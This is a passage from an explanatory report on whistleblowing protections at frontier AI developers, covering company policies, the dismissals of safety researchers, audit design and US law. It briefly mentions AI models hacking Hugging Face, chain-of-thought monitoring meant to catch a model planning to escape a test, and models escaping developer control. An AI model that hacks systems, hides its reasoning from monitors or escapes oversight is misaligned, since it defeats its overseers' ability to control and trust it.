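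The policy sets deadlines for reports of misconduct but not for safety concerns. OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. For some complaints, including retaliation, it may check on the person again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes. Even a two-day deadline for safety concerns would have been slow for a launch as quick as GPT-6 Astra's.

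An engineer might get the deadlines to apply by describing the problem as misconduct. OpenAI treats an intentional breach of its safety policies as misconduct, so it would investigate a report that a manager deliberately skipped a required test. A report that the required test was too easy would go through the slower process, even though that problem could be more dangerous.

OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, including subtle forms such as isolating a person. Its definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Any employer would want that exception, but a vindictive manager could also use it, and the policy doesn't explain how an investigator should distinguish honest feedback from retaliation. Staff may report to an outside authority without telling the company first, but the policy also lists unauthorised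 disclosure to third parties as misconduct. An employee who discusses a danger with an outside researcher may therefore be raising a concern and breaking a rule at the same time.

### How much OpenAI's policy improved

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, had criticised OpenAI's 2024 policy and discussed its findings with the company's leaders. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version significantly or partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical, and called it the most comprehensive policy published by any frontier developer. OpenAI said that it had already been revising the policy, so AIWI may not have caused the changes.

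AIWI particularly welcomed the larger role for Compliance. Under the old policy, the legal department handled many reports, even though a company's lawyers must act in the company's interest and may later have to defend it against the person who complained. AIWI also gave credit for the new deadlines, but they are a smaller gain than they appear because they don't cover safety concerns.

The policy still has serious gaps. OpenAI doesn't explain how independent Compliance is from its lawyers, personnel department and executives. An employee who disagrees with the outcome has no right of appeal and no stated way to go directly to the Safety and Security Committee. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said staff could report to a board member or committee. If they still can, the policy should explain how.

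An employee also might not be able to enforce the policy in court. An internal policy doesn't create legal rights unless the company makes it binding, and standard at-will contracts usually leave the employer free to dismiss people. AIWI notes that the policy doesn't tell staff that its promises may be voluntary. An employee who relied on the policy's ban on retaliation might discover after losing their job that the ban gave them no protection beyond existing law.

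AIWI therefore advises people to consult an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern. It cites research on federal whistleblower laws in which more than nine in ten cases of corporate retaliation involved people who had reported internally. This shows that keeping a complaint inside the company doesn't reliably protect the person who makes it. It doesn't prove that internal reporting is more dangerous than going to a regulator, because most whistleblowers report internally first and would make up most of the cases even if the risks were equal.

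### What other developers have published

Anthropic published a policy around the end of 2025. According to AIWI, it covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which makes it narrower than OpenAI's. An employee could report that managers had ignored a required safeguard, but might have no breach to report if the safeguard was never required. For example, if executives had chosen to sell Claude Mythos Preview to everyone, an employee who objected could not necessarily have reported the decision as a breach.

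Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that its whistleblowing policy, which was then private, covered credible safety concerns even when no specific rule had been broken. It also said its agreements contained no confidentiality or non-disparagement clauses that could deter people from disclosing AI risks. OpenAI and Google said their agreements could limit public disclosure but not reports made internally or to regulators.

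Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published whistleblowing policies by late January 2026, according to AIWI, though the Future of Life Institute found that Google's public code of conduct lists ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation. Meta's code refers to a whistleblower policy that outsiders can't find. xAI has said that its employees have protections when they tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. That wording would exclude a serious danger that is some months away.

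In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute scored the quality of the companies' whistleblowing arrangements, using both public documents and survey answers. It marked individual items from 0 to 10, and the overall score is the average of five categories:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Ways to report, and who can use them | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
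| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Investigation process | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Checks on whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The order of the top three means little, because Anthropic scored 0 for making its policy easy to find, and a 10 on that item alone would have moved it from third place to first. The scores also predate OpenAI's new policy and Anthropic's published one. The differences between categories are more useful. The three leading companies did well on inviting reports but badly on what happens after a report is made, and none of the five scored any points for giving people a right of appeal.

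### Why a good policy may not mean good treatment

Google had the highest overall score in that assessment, and scored 7 out of 10 for stating that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements can't prevent safety-related whistleblowing. A year later, its researchers in London were protesting against a lifetime ban on criticising the company. A company can have both policies because an exception for reports to regulators still leaves employees unable to speak publicly, but a reader of the scores would not have guessed that the ban existed.

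A company can also follow its policy while making life unpleasant for people who use it, for example by giving them duller projects or leaving them out of meetings. One insider who answered an AIWI survey expected official reporting to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". A former insider said that managers automatically learned when someone attended training on whistleblowing. AIWI's *AI Companies*, which reports these accounts, doesn't give the number of respondents, and people with bad experiences may have been more willing to answer. But employees who believe that reporting will hurt them will avoid official channels, even if they are wrong.

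OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation, but three safety researchers the company dismissed in October 2026 said it had punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The policy's text cannot settle that dispute. Karl Koch, who leads AIWI and has long campaigned for stronger protection, sided with the researchers in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026). He argued that under voluntary rules a company shares only what it wants to.

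Companies could provide better evidence by publishing how many reports they receive, how long they take to answer, how many people leave after reporting and how many complain of retaliation. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, slightly more than half published statistics on their whistleblowing cases. AIWI found in 2025 that none of the main AI developers did. The figures would need careful reading, because a company that receives no reports may have made its staff too afraid to report. A George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies found that those with more reports tended to face fewer government fines and serious lawsuits.

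### Hiding a report among random audits

An anonymous hotline hides the name of the person reporting, but the company may still work out who it was. Suppose only four people know that a test went wrong, and one of them tells an outside auditor. If the auditor arrives the following week, the company has only four suspects. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) proposes adding randomness to the auditor's choices, so that the company can't be sure whether a report caused the visit.

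In this system, one auditor watches several companies, or several teams within a company. It counts the reports about each one since its last audit and adds a random number to each count. It then audits whichever has the highest total and resets that count to zero. A company with no reports against it will sometimes be audited, which gives anyone who does report plausible deniability.

A number called δ (delta) measures the protection. Whatever method a company uses to guess from the audits whether a particular person filed a particular report, it must satisfy

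chance of a correct accusation ≤ chance of a false accusation + δ

The first chance applies if the person filed the report, and the second if they did not. Richter and Kusner prove that watching the audits can then raise the company's overall chance of guessing correctly by at most δ/2. If δ is 0.1 and the company starts with even odds, it can be right at most 55% of the time. This holds even if the company knows exactly how the system works and what every other report is.

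Richter and Kusner show that a simpler approach, picking a company at random on some occasions and following the reports on the others, works badly. With five companies, a purely random auditor misses the one with the most reports 80% of the time. If δ is 0.1, the simpler approach must still miss it at least 70% of the time, however many reports there are. Adding noise to the counts works better because a large enough number of reports can overcome the noise. By their formula, with the same δ, five companies and 12 audits, the first audit would miss a company with 20 more reports than any other at most about 2% of the time, and one with 10 more at most about 38% of the time.

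Frontier developers may never generate that many reports about one danger. The guarantee also means that a single report can raise the chance of an audit by at most 10 percentage points if δ is 0.1. If only one employee knew about an impending disaster, that employee would be well protected, but their report probably wouldn't trigger an audit. The auditor could choose a larger δ, but that would make the reporter easier to identify. No design can avoid this trade-off, because if a single report reliably triggers an audit, the audit reveals that somebody reported.

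Protection also weakens for people who report more than once. Three reports triple the bound, from 0.1 to 0.3. The auditor must be trustworthy, since it sees the real counts. Richter and Kusner tested their system only in simulations. The system doesn't help a reporter if the company's access logs show who opened a file, or if colleagues already suspect them. It also needs an auditor that can choose which company to visit, but under the White House Accord and the Illinois law, each developer hires its own auditor.

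## What has happened to employees who objected from inside?

Many employees object openly rather than through an anonymous hotline, often because finding problems is their job. Some have lost their jobs afterward. The company has usually given a reason other than the objection, most often that the employee mishandled confidential information, and outsiders have rarely seen enough evidence to judge who was right.

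### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all members of its safety staff. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI asked to investigate how its models came to hack Hugging Face in July. Balesni, a founding member of the testing organisation Apollo Research, also worked on that investigation. Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025. There she helped run the programme that writes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

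Korbak and Balesni also worked on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another model reads the intermediate steps a reasoning model writes before it answers, looking for signs of, say, a plan to escape from a test. This stops working if the steps no longer match what the model is doing, or if a new design lets the model reason without writing. Korbak had been looking for the cause of a drop in monitorability in OpenAI's Astra models. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to prevent further drops.

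Such a commitment could stop OpenAI from using a more efficient design, so the company had a possible motive for wanting the two men gone. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, shared their main concern. He had publicly called this kind of monitoring fragile and said he wanted to prevent a race toward models that nobody can monitor.

OpenAI told CBS News that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The company did not identify the information. Tech Times UK mentioned reports that some of it may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation (*OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information*, 2026).

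#### What the three said

The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October with *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. In it, each defended their own conduct in turn. They added details in posts on X.

Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said he was told the reason only verbally, and that it was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In the letter, the three argued that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was still writing the relevant policies during it, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026)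 reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation when it spoke to Fortune.

Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT didn't do so. She said the executive's messages appeared in the same inbox as her own, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access. Her account should be fairly easy to check, because IT departments normally keep such requests.

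The accusation against Balesni is the least clear. The letter described his work with other companies, which he had discussed with board members and senior executives. He had also checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". He may be right, but he has not published any message or document showing the decision-makers' reasons.

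All three denied leaking material for a 1 September article in The Information about the technique behind Astra. They pointed out that the article had damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had also heard a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for the board, but OpenAI had never raised the allegation with them.

The three did not ask for their jobs back. They asked OpenAI to do three things:

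- Keep Sam Altman's promise of 12 September to place outside auditors inside the company. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR.
- Preserve its ability to monitor frontier models, and not go ahead with developments that would weaken it further while the company relies on it for safety.
- Publicly reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and set out clearly how they may work with external safety organisations.

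OpenAI could grant the last request without settling who was right about the dismissals. A written rule would protect employees who follow it and give the company a stronger case against anyone who breaks it.

#### What OpenAI replied

OpenAI responded the next day that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). The company said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed. It also praised their contributions and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

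CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quoted OpenAI's statement that the three had violated "clear policies", but the researchers said the policies on the Hugging Face investigation were still changing. An outsider could settle much of this dispute by reading the policies and checking their dates, but ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that OpenAI gave no specifics. Employers often withhold the details of a dismissal to protect other people's privacy or avoid a defamation claim, so OpenAI's silence does not prove a bad motive.

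Twenty House Democrats then wrote to Altman asking him to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). Their letter puts some political pressure on the company but cannot force it to hand over its files. None of the three researchers appears to have sued OpenAI by early December.

The dismissals may discourage other employees even if OpenAI was right about all three. Staff who don't know which act crossed the line will tend to avoid anything similar, including useful conversations with outside investigators. Nolan (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. METR's investigation was an exception, and Korbak was the person who made it work from day to day.

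### Earlier dismissals at OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people might control AI much more capable than themselves. In 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its models and research secrets. He shared it with colleagues and executives and, after a serious security incident, with board members. By his account, the human resources department gave him a formal warning for sharing it with the board.

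OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and his colleague Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 after an internal investigation into leaks. Silicon UK reported that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about future safety measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He also said OpenAI had told him that he was fired, rather than given another warning, because of a security memo he had written.

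OpenAI denied that Aschenbrenner's security concerns had led to his departure. If his account of what the company told him is accurate, it would be unusually direct evidence of retaliation, but the public has no other account of the conversation. OpenAI may also have had a motive that had little to do with safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman five months before the firing.

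Aschenbrenner, Korbak and Balesni all say they dealt with outside researchers in good faith. Safety staff may break information rules more often than their colleagues because they need more outside help, or OpenAI may enforce those rules more strictly against people it finds troublesome. Records of how OpenAI treats engineers who share too much with a supplier, for example, would help distinguish between these explanations.

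In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice-president who led its product policy team. She had told colleagues that she opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which would produce erotica, and that she doubted the company could keep it away from teenagers. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male coworker, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to a Wall Street Journal report that KFGO summarised. The company also said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

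A discrimination case involves a colleague with a strong claim to privacy, so OpenAI could hardly publish even overwhelming evidence. Outsiders can't tell whether the accusation was false, or whether it was true and OpenAI would have dismissed any executive for the same conduct. The company may also have had a real complaint but treated her more harshly because she had become inconvenient.

### Timnit Gebru at Google

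Google and Timnit Gebru disagreed about whether she had been dismissed. Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team and in 2020 co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of large language models, including their environmental impact and the biases they learn from their training text. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She asked for a fuller explanation, including who had reviewed the paper, and said that if she didn't get one, she would agree on a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group, criticising how Google treated women and minorities.

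On 2 December 2020 Google told Gebru that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect and that her email to the group was not how it expected a manager to behave. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Her offer to leave somewhat supports Google's account, but she had proposed to negotiate a date, and Google cut off her access at once.

Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the authors had given reviewers one day's notice instead of the required two weeks and that the paper ignored relevant research. Colleagues replied that Google often approved papers on equally short notice. If they were right, Google enforced a rule against Gebru that it usually waived. That selective enforcement would be better evidence of an unstated motive than the timing alone, although it wouldn't show which of her criticisms had annoyed the company.

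More than 2,600 Google employees signed a letter protesting Timnit Gebru's departure. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for the way her departure had led some staff to question their place at Google, and promised a review. Google finished the review in February 2021 and changed some of its procedures, but did not publish the findings.

That month Google also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru. Mitchell had used a program to search her own work email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data outside the company. She may well have broken a security rule while looking for evidence of discrimination. Employees in her position may need internal documents to prove their case, but copying those documents can give the company a legitimate reason to dismiss them.

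### Cases at other developers

Google also fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer, in July 2022. He believed its chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and published his conversations with it after managers rejected the idea. Google said he had broken its data security policies. Because he had openly published internal material and few experts shared his view, his case mostly shows that companies enforce confidentiality. It also shows that employees who sincerely object and are punished for it can be wrong.

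In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud computing and AI tools to the Israeli government. Google said all of them had been directly involved in disrupting its offices. The organisers said some were only bystanders, and complained to the federal labour board. An employer can reasonably stop people from occupying an executive's office, so the dispute is mainly about the employees who say they took no part in the sit-ins.

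The clearest recent case at Meta concerns privacy rather than the release of an AI model. Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, sued Meta in September 2025. He says he warned executives, including Mark Zuckerberg, that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data. He alleges that managers then gave him bad reviews and dismissed him in February 2025. Meta says his work was poor, and a federal agency that handles whistleblower complaints had rejected his claim before he sued. Bad reviews that begin after a complaint are hard to interpret because they may be retaliation or a response to worse work.

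Benjamin De Kraker resigned from xAI in February 2025 over a post on X in which he ranked AI models by coding ability and placed the unreleased Grok 3 below some of OpenAI's models. He said the company told him to delete the post or lose his job because it revealed confidential information, although Elon Musk had already discussed Grok 3 in public. De Kraker's post wasn't a safety warning, but if a company reacts this way to a mild opinion about quality, its employees probably won't say much about safety in public.

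No comparable dispute at Anthropic seems to have become public, which is mildly encouraging. But Anthropic has employed far fewer people than Google or Meta for most of its history, and some of its older severance agreements forbade criticism, so a dismissed employee might have been unable to talk about what had happened.

### Employees who were heard, or at least kept their jobs

Journalists are much more likely to report that a company fired a safety researcher than that it took the researcher's advice. William Saunders and his colleagues, for example, persuaded OpenAI to strengthen a draft of its Preparedness Framework, and the public knows this only because Saunders later described it. The published cases therefore probably make companies look less willing to listen than they are.

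Employees' best-known success was against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which Google used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. Google announced that June that it would not renew the contract, and soon afterward promised not to develop AI for weapons. In 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a similar letter against military contracts. Google did not end those contracts, though there is no public sign that it dismissed anyone for signing. In February 2025, when it had more competitors for military work and its staff had less influence, Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

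Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, got part of what he wanted and kept his job. In December 2023 he found that the company's image generator, which used an OpenAI model, could produce violent and sexualised pictures. He reported this internally and urged Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards. When he published an open letter to OpenAI's board, Microsoft's lawyers told him to take it down. In March 2024 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's own board. Within days Microsoft blocked several of the prompts he had complained about, but it kept the product on sale. Media coverage of his letters may have had more effect than his internal reports, which Microsoft had received three months earlier.

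Joshua Achiam led a team concerned with OpenAI's mission when the company subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring. In October 2025 he wrote publicly that this "doesn't seem great", and that saying so was possibly a risk to his whole career. He kept his job, and four months later OpenAI disbanded his team and named him chief futurist. The change might have been a promotion, a way of moving him aside or an unrelated reorganisation.

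In 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. According to Korbak and colleagues, its title used a word that Wang had introduced. By the end of November, OpenAI's leaders were calling for shared limits. The petition wasn't the only possible influence on them, since rivals were pressing for the same thing and the leaders may have had their own reasons. Nobody has reported that OpenAI punished people for signing. A company can replace three researchers fairly easily, but losing hundreds of employees at once would stop much of its work, as OpenAI's directors discovered in 2023. This protects employees who object in large numbers, but not an employee who is the only one to notice a problem.

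### Why retaliation is hard to prove

A dismissal is retaliation if the company would have kept the employee had they stayed quiet. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so people have to infer it from indirect evidence.

Timing, the usual evidence that a dismissal was retaliation, reveals much less when the employee raises concerns all the time. A safety researcher who reports a problem every month will always have reported one in the month before being dismissed. OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang about a month after METR published its report on the Hugging Face hack and The Information published its article on Astra, and less than three weeks after Altman promised outside evaluators more access. Almost any date that autumn would have looked suspicious because so much was happening.

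A company can also have mixed motives for dismissing someone. For example, an engineer might send a confidential file to the wrong person, which would normally earn a warning, but a manager who is tired of the engineer's objections chooses dismissal instead. The engineer did break a rule, but would have kept the job if they hadn't objected. Aschenbrenner describes something close to this. Proving the breach doesn't settle such a dispute, because the disagreement is over why the company chose that punishment.

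The company holds most of the evidence about why it dismissed an employee. The employee typically loses access to email, messages and files the same day, and may never learn who proposed the dismissal or when. Executives can also decide in a conversation that leaves no record. An employee who saves documents in advance risks being fired, as Mitchell was.

Comparing employees who object with those who don't would help, but outsiders almost never have the figures, and even good figures might be inconclusive. For example, a company might have 1,000 employees, 100 of whom have raised a serious concern. In one year it might dismiss 27 of the 900 who said nothing (3%) and 6 of the 100 who objected (6%), which is twice the rate. But if objecting made no difference and each of the 100 had an independent 3% chance of dismissal, six or more of them would lose their jobs in about 8% of years.

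Suppose a much larger sample confirmed that employees who object are dismissed at twice the rate of those who don't. If retaliation explained the difference, the company would have dismissed about three of the six anyway, so each of the six would have roughly an even chance of being a victim of retaliation. But the higher rate might have an innocent cause. For example, people who object may tend to handle more sensitive information and so have more opportunities to break the rules.

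Settlements hide much of the remaining evidence. An employer may pay a dismissed worker to drop a claim and keep quiet, without admitting anything. Since a well-supported claim is worth more money, the public may never hear from the employees with the best evidence. But companies also settle weak claims because a trial would cost more, so even a disclosed settlement proves little.

### What an impartial investigator would need to see

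For all these difficulties, somebody with full access to a company's records could often reach a fairly confident answer. In the case of Korbak, Balesni and Wang, the investigator would need:

- **The start of OpenAI's inquiry.** Who asked for it, on what date and for what reason? An inquiry into a leak that happened to uncover three breaches would look quite different from one that began with a list of people whom managers found difficult.
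- **The rules at the time.** This means each version of the information policies, with dates, and any instructions that managers gave about METR or other outside groups. These would show whether the policies were clear before the researchers acted.
- **The alleged breaches themselves.** The investigator should read what Korbak and Balesni sent and check who had approved it. For Wang, the mailbox logs and IT requests should show when she asked to lose her access, when she opened the email and how quickly she reported it.
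- **The decision.** Drafts and messages among the executives could show whether anyone considered a warning, and whether they discussed the researchers' views on monitoring or their work with outsiders.
- **Similar cases.** If other employees had shared comparable material or opened an executive's email by mistake, what did OpenAI do to them? The best comparisons would be with people who had never criticised the company.
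- **Witnesses who can speak freely.** OpenAI would have to release current and former staff from any confidentiality terms that stopped them from talking to the investigator, and promise not to punish them.

The last two items would probably be the most informative. A company can write a policy that forbids nearly everything and then choose whom to enforce it against, so proof of a breach means little until someone checks how the company treats others who do the same.

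The investigator would also need to be independent of the executives who made the decision. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could hire an outside law firm, as the board hired WilmerHale after Altman's dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary of WilmerHale's report. For the three researchers, the investigator could keep the sensitive documents private but state publicly whether a clear rule existed, whether each person broke it, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for the same thing.

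## Which disclosures does the law protect?

Even if OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers because they raised concerns, the dismissals might have been legal. Most American employment is at-will, and the country has no single federal whistleblower law, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Congress has protected particular groups of workers, often after a scandal. The collapse of Enron, for example, led to protection for employees of listed companies who report fraud. Congress has not yet passed a whistleblower law for AI, so employees of frontier developers depend on state laws and on federal laws written for other industries.

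### What makes a disclosure protected

A court decides whether the law protects a report by looking at who made it, what they believed, what it was about and who received it. The report must qualify on all four points.

Whistleblower laws cover employees, but many leave out contractors, whom AI developers often use to test models. Small differences in how a law defines who is covered can exclude many people. According to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), the US Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the law that followed Enron. In many of these cases, the person worked for a subsidiary of a listed company rather than for the company itself. Congress amended the law in 2010 to cover employees of subsidiaries.

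Nearly every whistleblower law protects reports of lawbreaking, but far fewer protect reports of something dangerous but legal, the kind an AI safety researcher is most likely to make. Most laws protect reports to a regulator and many protect reports to a manager, but very few protect reports to a journalist.

The usual standard is "reasonable belief", which means that the employee actually believes the report and that someone with the same training and information could have reached the same conclusion. It doesn't matter if the report later turns out to be wrong. A few laws require only good faith, meaning honesty. Blake Lemoine, who thought Google's chatbot was sentient, was apparently sincere, so he might have met a good-faith test but failed a reasonableness test.

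### What an employee can win

An employee who wins a retaliation case may get their job back, along with the pay they missed, which some laws double. Reinstatement is often unattractive, though. A researcher might return after two years to a team that doesn't want them and has moved on to other models. Courts can also award damages for other losses, such as legal costs or harm to a career.

The burden of proof probably matters more than any of these, because the company usually holds the evidence about its own motives. Under California's law and several federal ones, the employee must first show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. The employer must then prove, by "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

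This helps most when the employer had mixed motives, as in the earlier example of an outspoken engineer who sent a confidential file to the wrong person. Under an ordinary burden of proof, the breach might be enough to defeat the engineer's claim. Under the divided burden, the company would need strong evidence that it dismisses people for that mistake even when they haven't objected to anything. If three other engineers had made the same mistake and received only a warning, the company would probably lose.

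### Federal laws that reach AI staff

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives whistleblowers double back pay, but it protects only people who have reported violations of securities law to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the act did not protect Paul Somers, a vice-president who lost his job after reporting suspected violations to senior managers, because he had not told the SEC.

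Dodd-Frank could protect an employee of an AI developer who reports a safety problem, if the problem also involves fraud on investors. For instance, a developer might tell people buying its shares that it had fixed a dangerous flaw when it had not. The rules against fraud apply to private companies too. But the law protects the employee only if they tell the SEC before the company retaliates, and most employees tell a manager first.

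The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects internal reports. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, the Act may cover staff of publicly traded companies with AI products if they disclose securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of SEC rules. Staff at Google and Meta can therefore use it, but staff at privately held developers generally can't.

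A separate SEC rule, 21F-17, forbids anyone to stop or hinder a person from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over severance agreements that made departing staff give up their right to whistleblower awards. The rule makes some gag clauses legally risky, but it depends on the SEC to enforce it, and it doesn't help someone who wants to tell another agency about a dangerous model.

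American labour law protects employees who act together to improve their pay or working conditions, even if they have no union. It sometimes protects appeals to the press. Staff who jointly protested against a gag clause in their own contracts would have a decent claim, but their claim would be much weaker if they protested that a model could help terrorists, since danger to the public isn't normally a working condition. The law also excludes supervisors and usually doesn't protect an employee who objects alone.

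### California and New York

When Bullock and Arnold (2025) wrote *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, the most important protection for staff at frontier developers was California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code. The law protects employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of federal, state or local law to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Every new legal duty on developers automatically extends this protection to staff who report violations of that duty.

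Section 1102.5 doesn't cover contractors or dangers that break no law, two gaps that particularly affect AI staff. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law covers both. Workers there can report a practice that they reasonably believe poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" to a supervisor or a public body, which includes courts, regulators, and members of Congress and state legislatures. They must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, but they can skip this step in some cases, such as when the danger is imminent and serious.

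Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among the states. *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) says Illinois also protects good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger. But most of the industry's American staff probably work in California, so these better laws cover relatively few of them.

### What SB 53 added

SB 53, the California law that requires developers to publish safety frameworks, also extended the state's whistleblower protections in 2026. They now cover any employee who reports a breach of SB 53, such as a false statement about a framework or a failure to report a serious incident. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls this the law's major success. Previously, an employee who knew that a published safety claim was false might have had no violation to report.

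SB 53 protects a smaller group when the developer has broken no law. A "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, may report a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk". That definition might include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team, and a court may have to decide. An engineer who noticed a problem while preparing a launch could easily fall outside it.

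A catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human supervision.
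- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

This definition therefore does not protect an employee who fears that a model will help criminals attack a power grid if the criminals would direct the attack themselves, no matter how many people the attack might hurt. The numerical threshold is also poorly suited to a first warning, because a tester can often show that a model is dangerous without being able to show whether it would injure 40 people or 60.

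An earlier version of the bill protected any "employee" who reported a "critical risk", according to a California Legislature analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened the safeguards. "Illusion" seems too strong, since all employees can still report violations of SB 53. The change did the most harm to people who see a danger before anyone has broken a rule.

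Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports from covered employees. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly summaries to the company's directors. AIWI found no explicit commitment to either in OpenAI's 2026 policy, although the policy seems to open the anonymous channel to all staff, which SB 53 doesn't require.

An employee needs only good faith to use this channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone could report in good faith, lose their anonymity and then find that their evidence was too weak for a retaliation claim. SB 53 doesn't explicitly prohibit a company from trying to identify who made a report.

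California can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. An employee can also sue, but Tech Policy Press's *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticised the lack of compensatory and punitive damages and predicted long, expensive litigation over what an employee who wins can claim.

SB 53's computing threshold also limits its whistleblower protections. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could identify only two developers above the threshold from public information, OpenAI and xAI. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it, so the law could leave out a very capable developer.

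### The European Union and Britain

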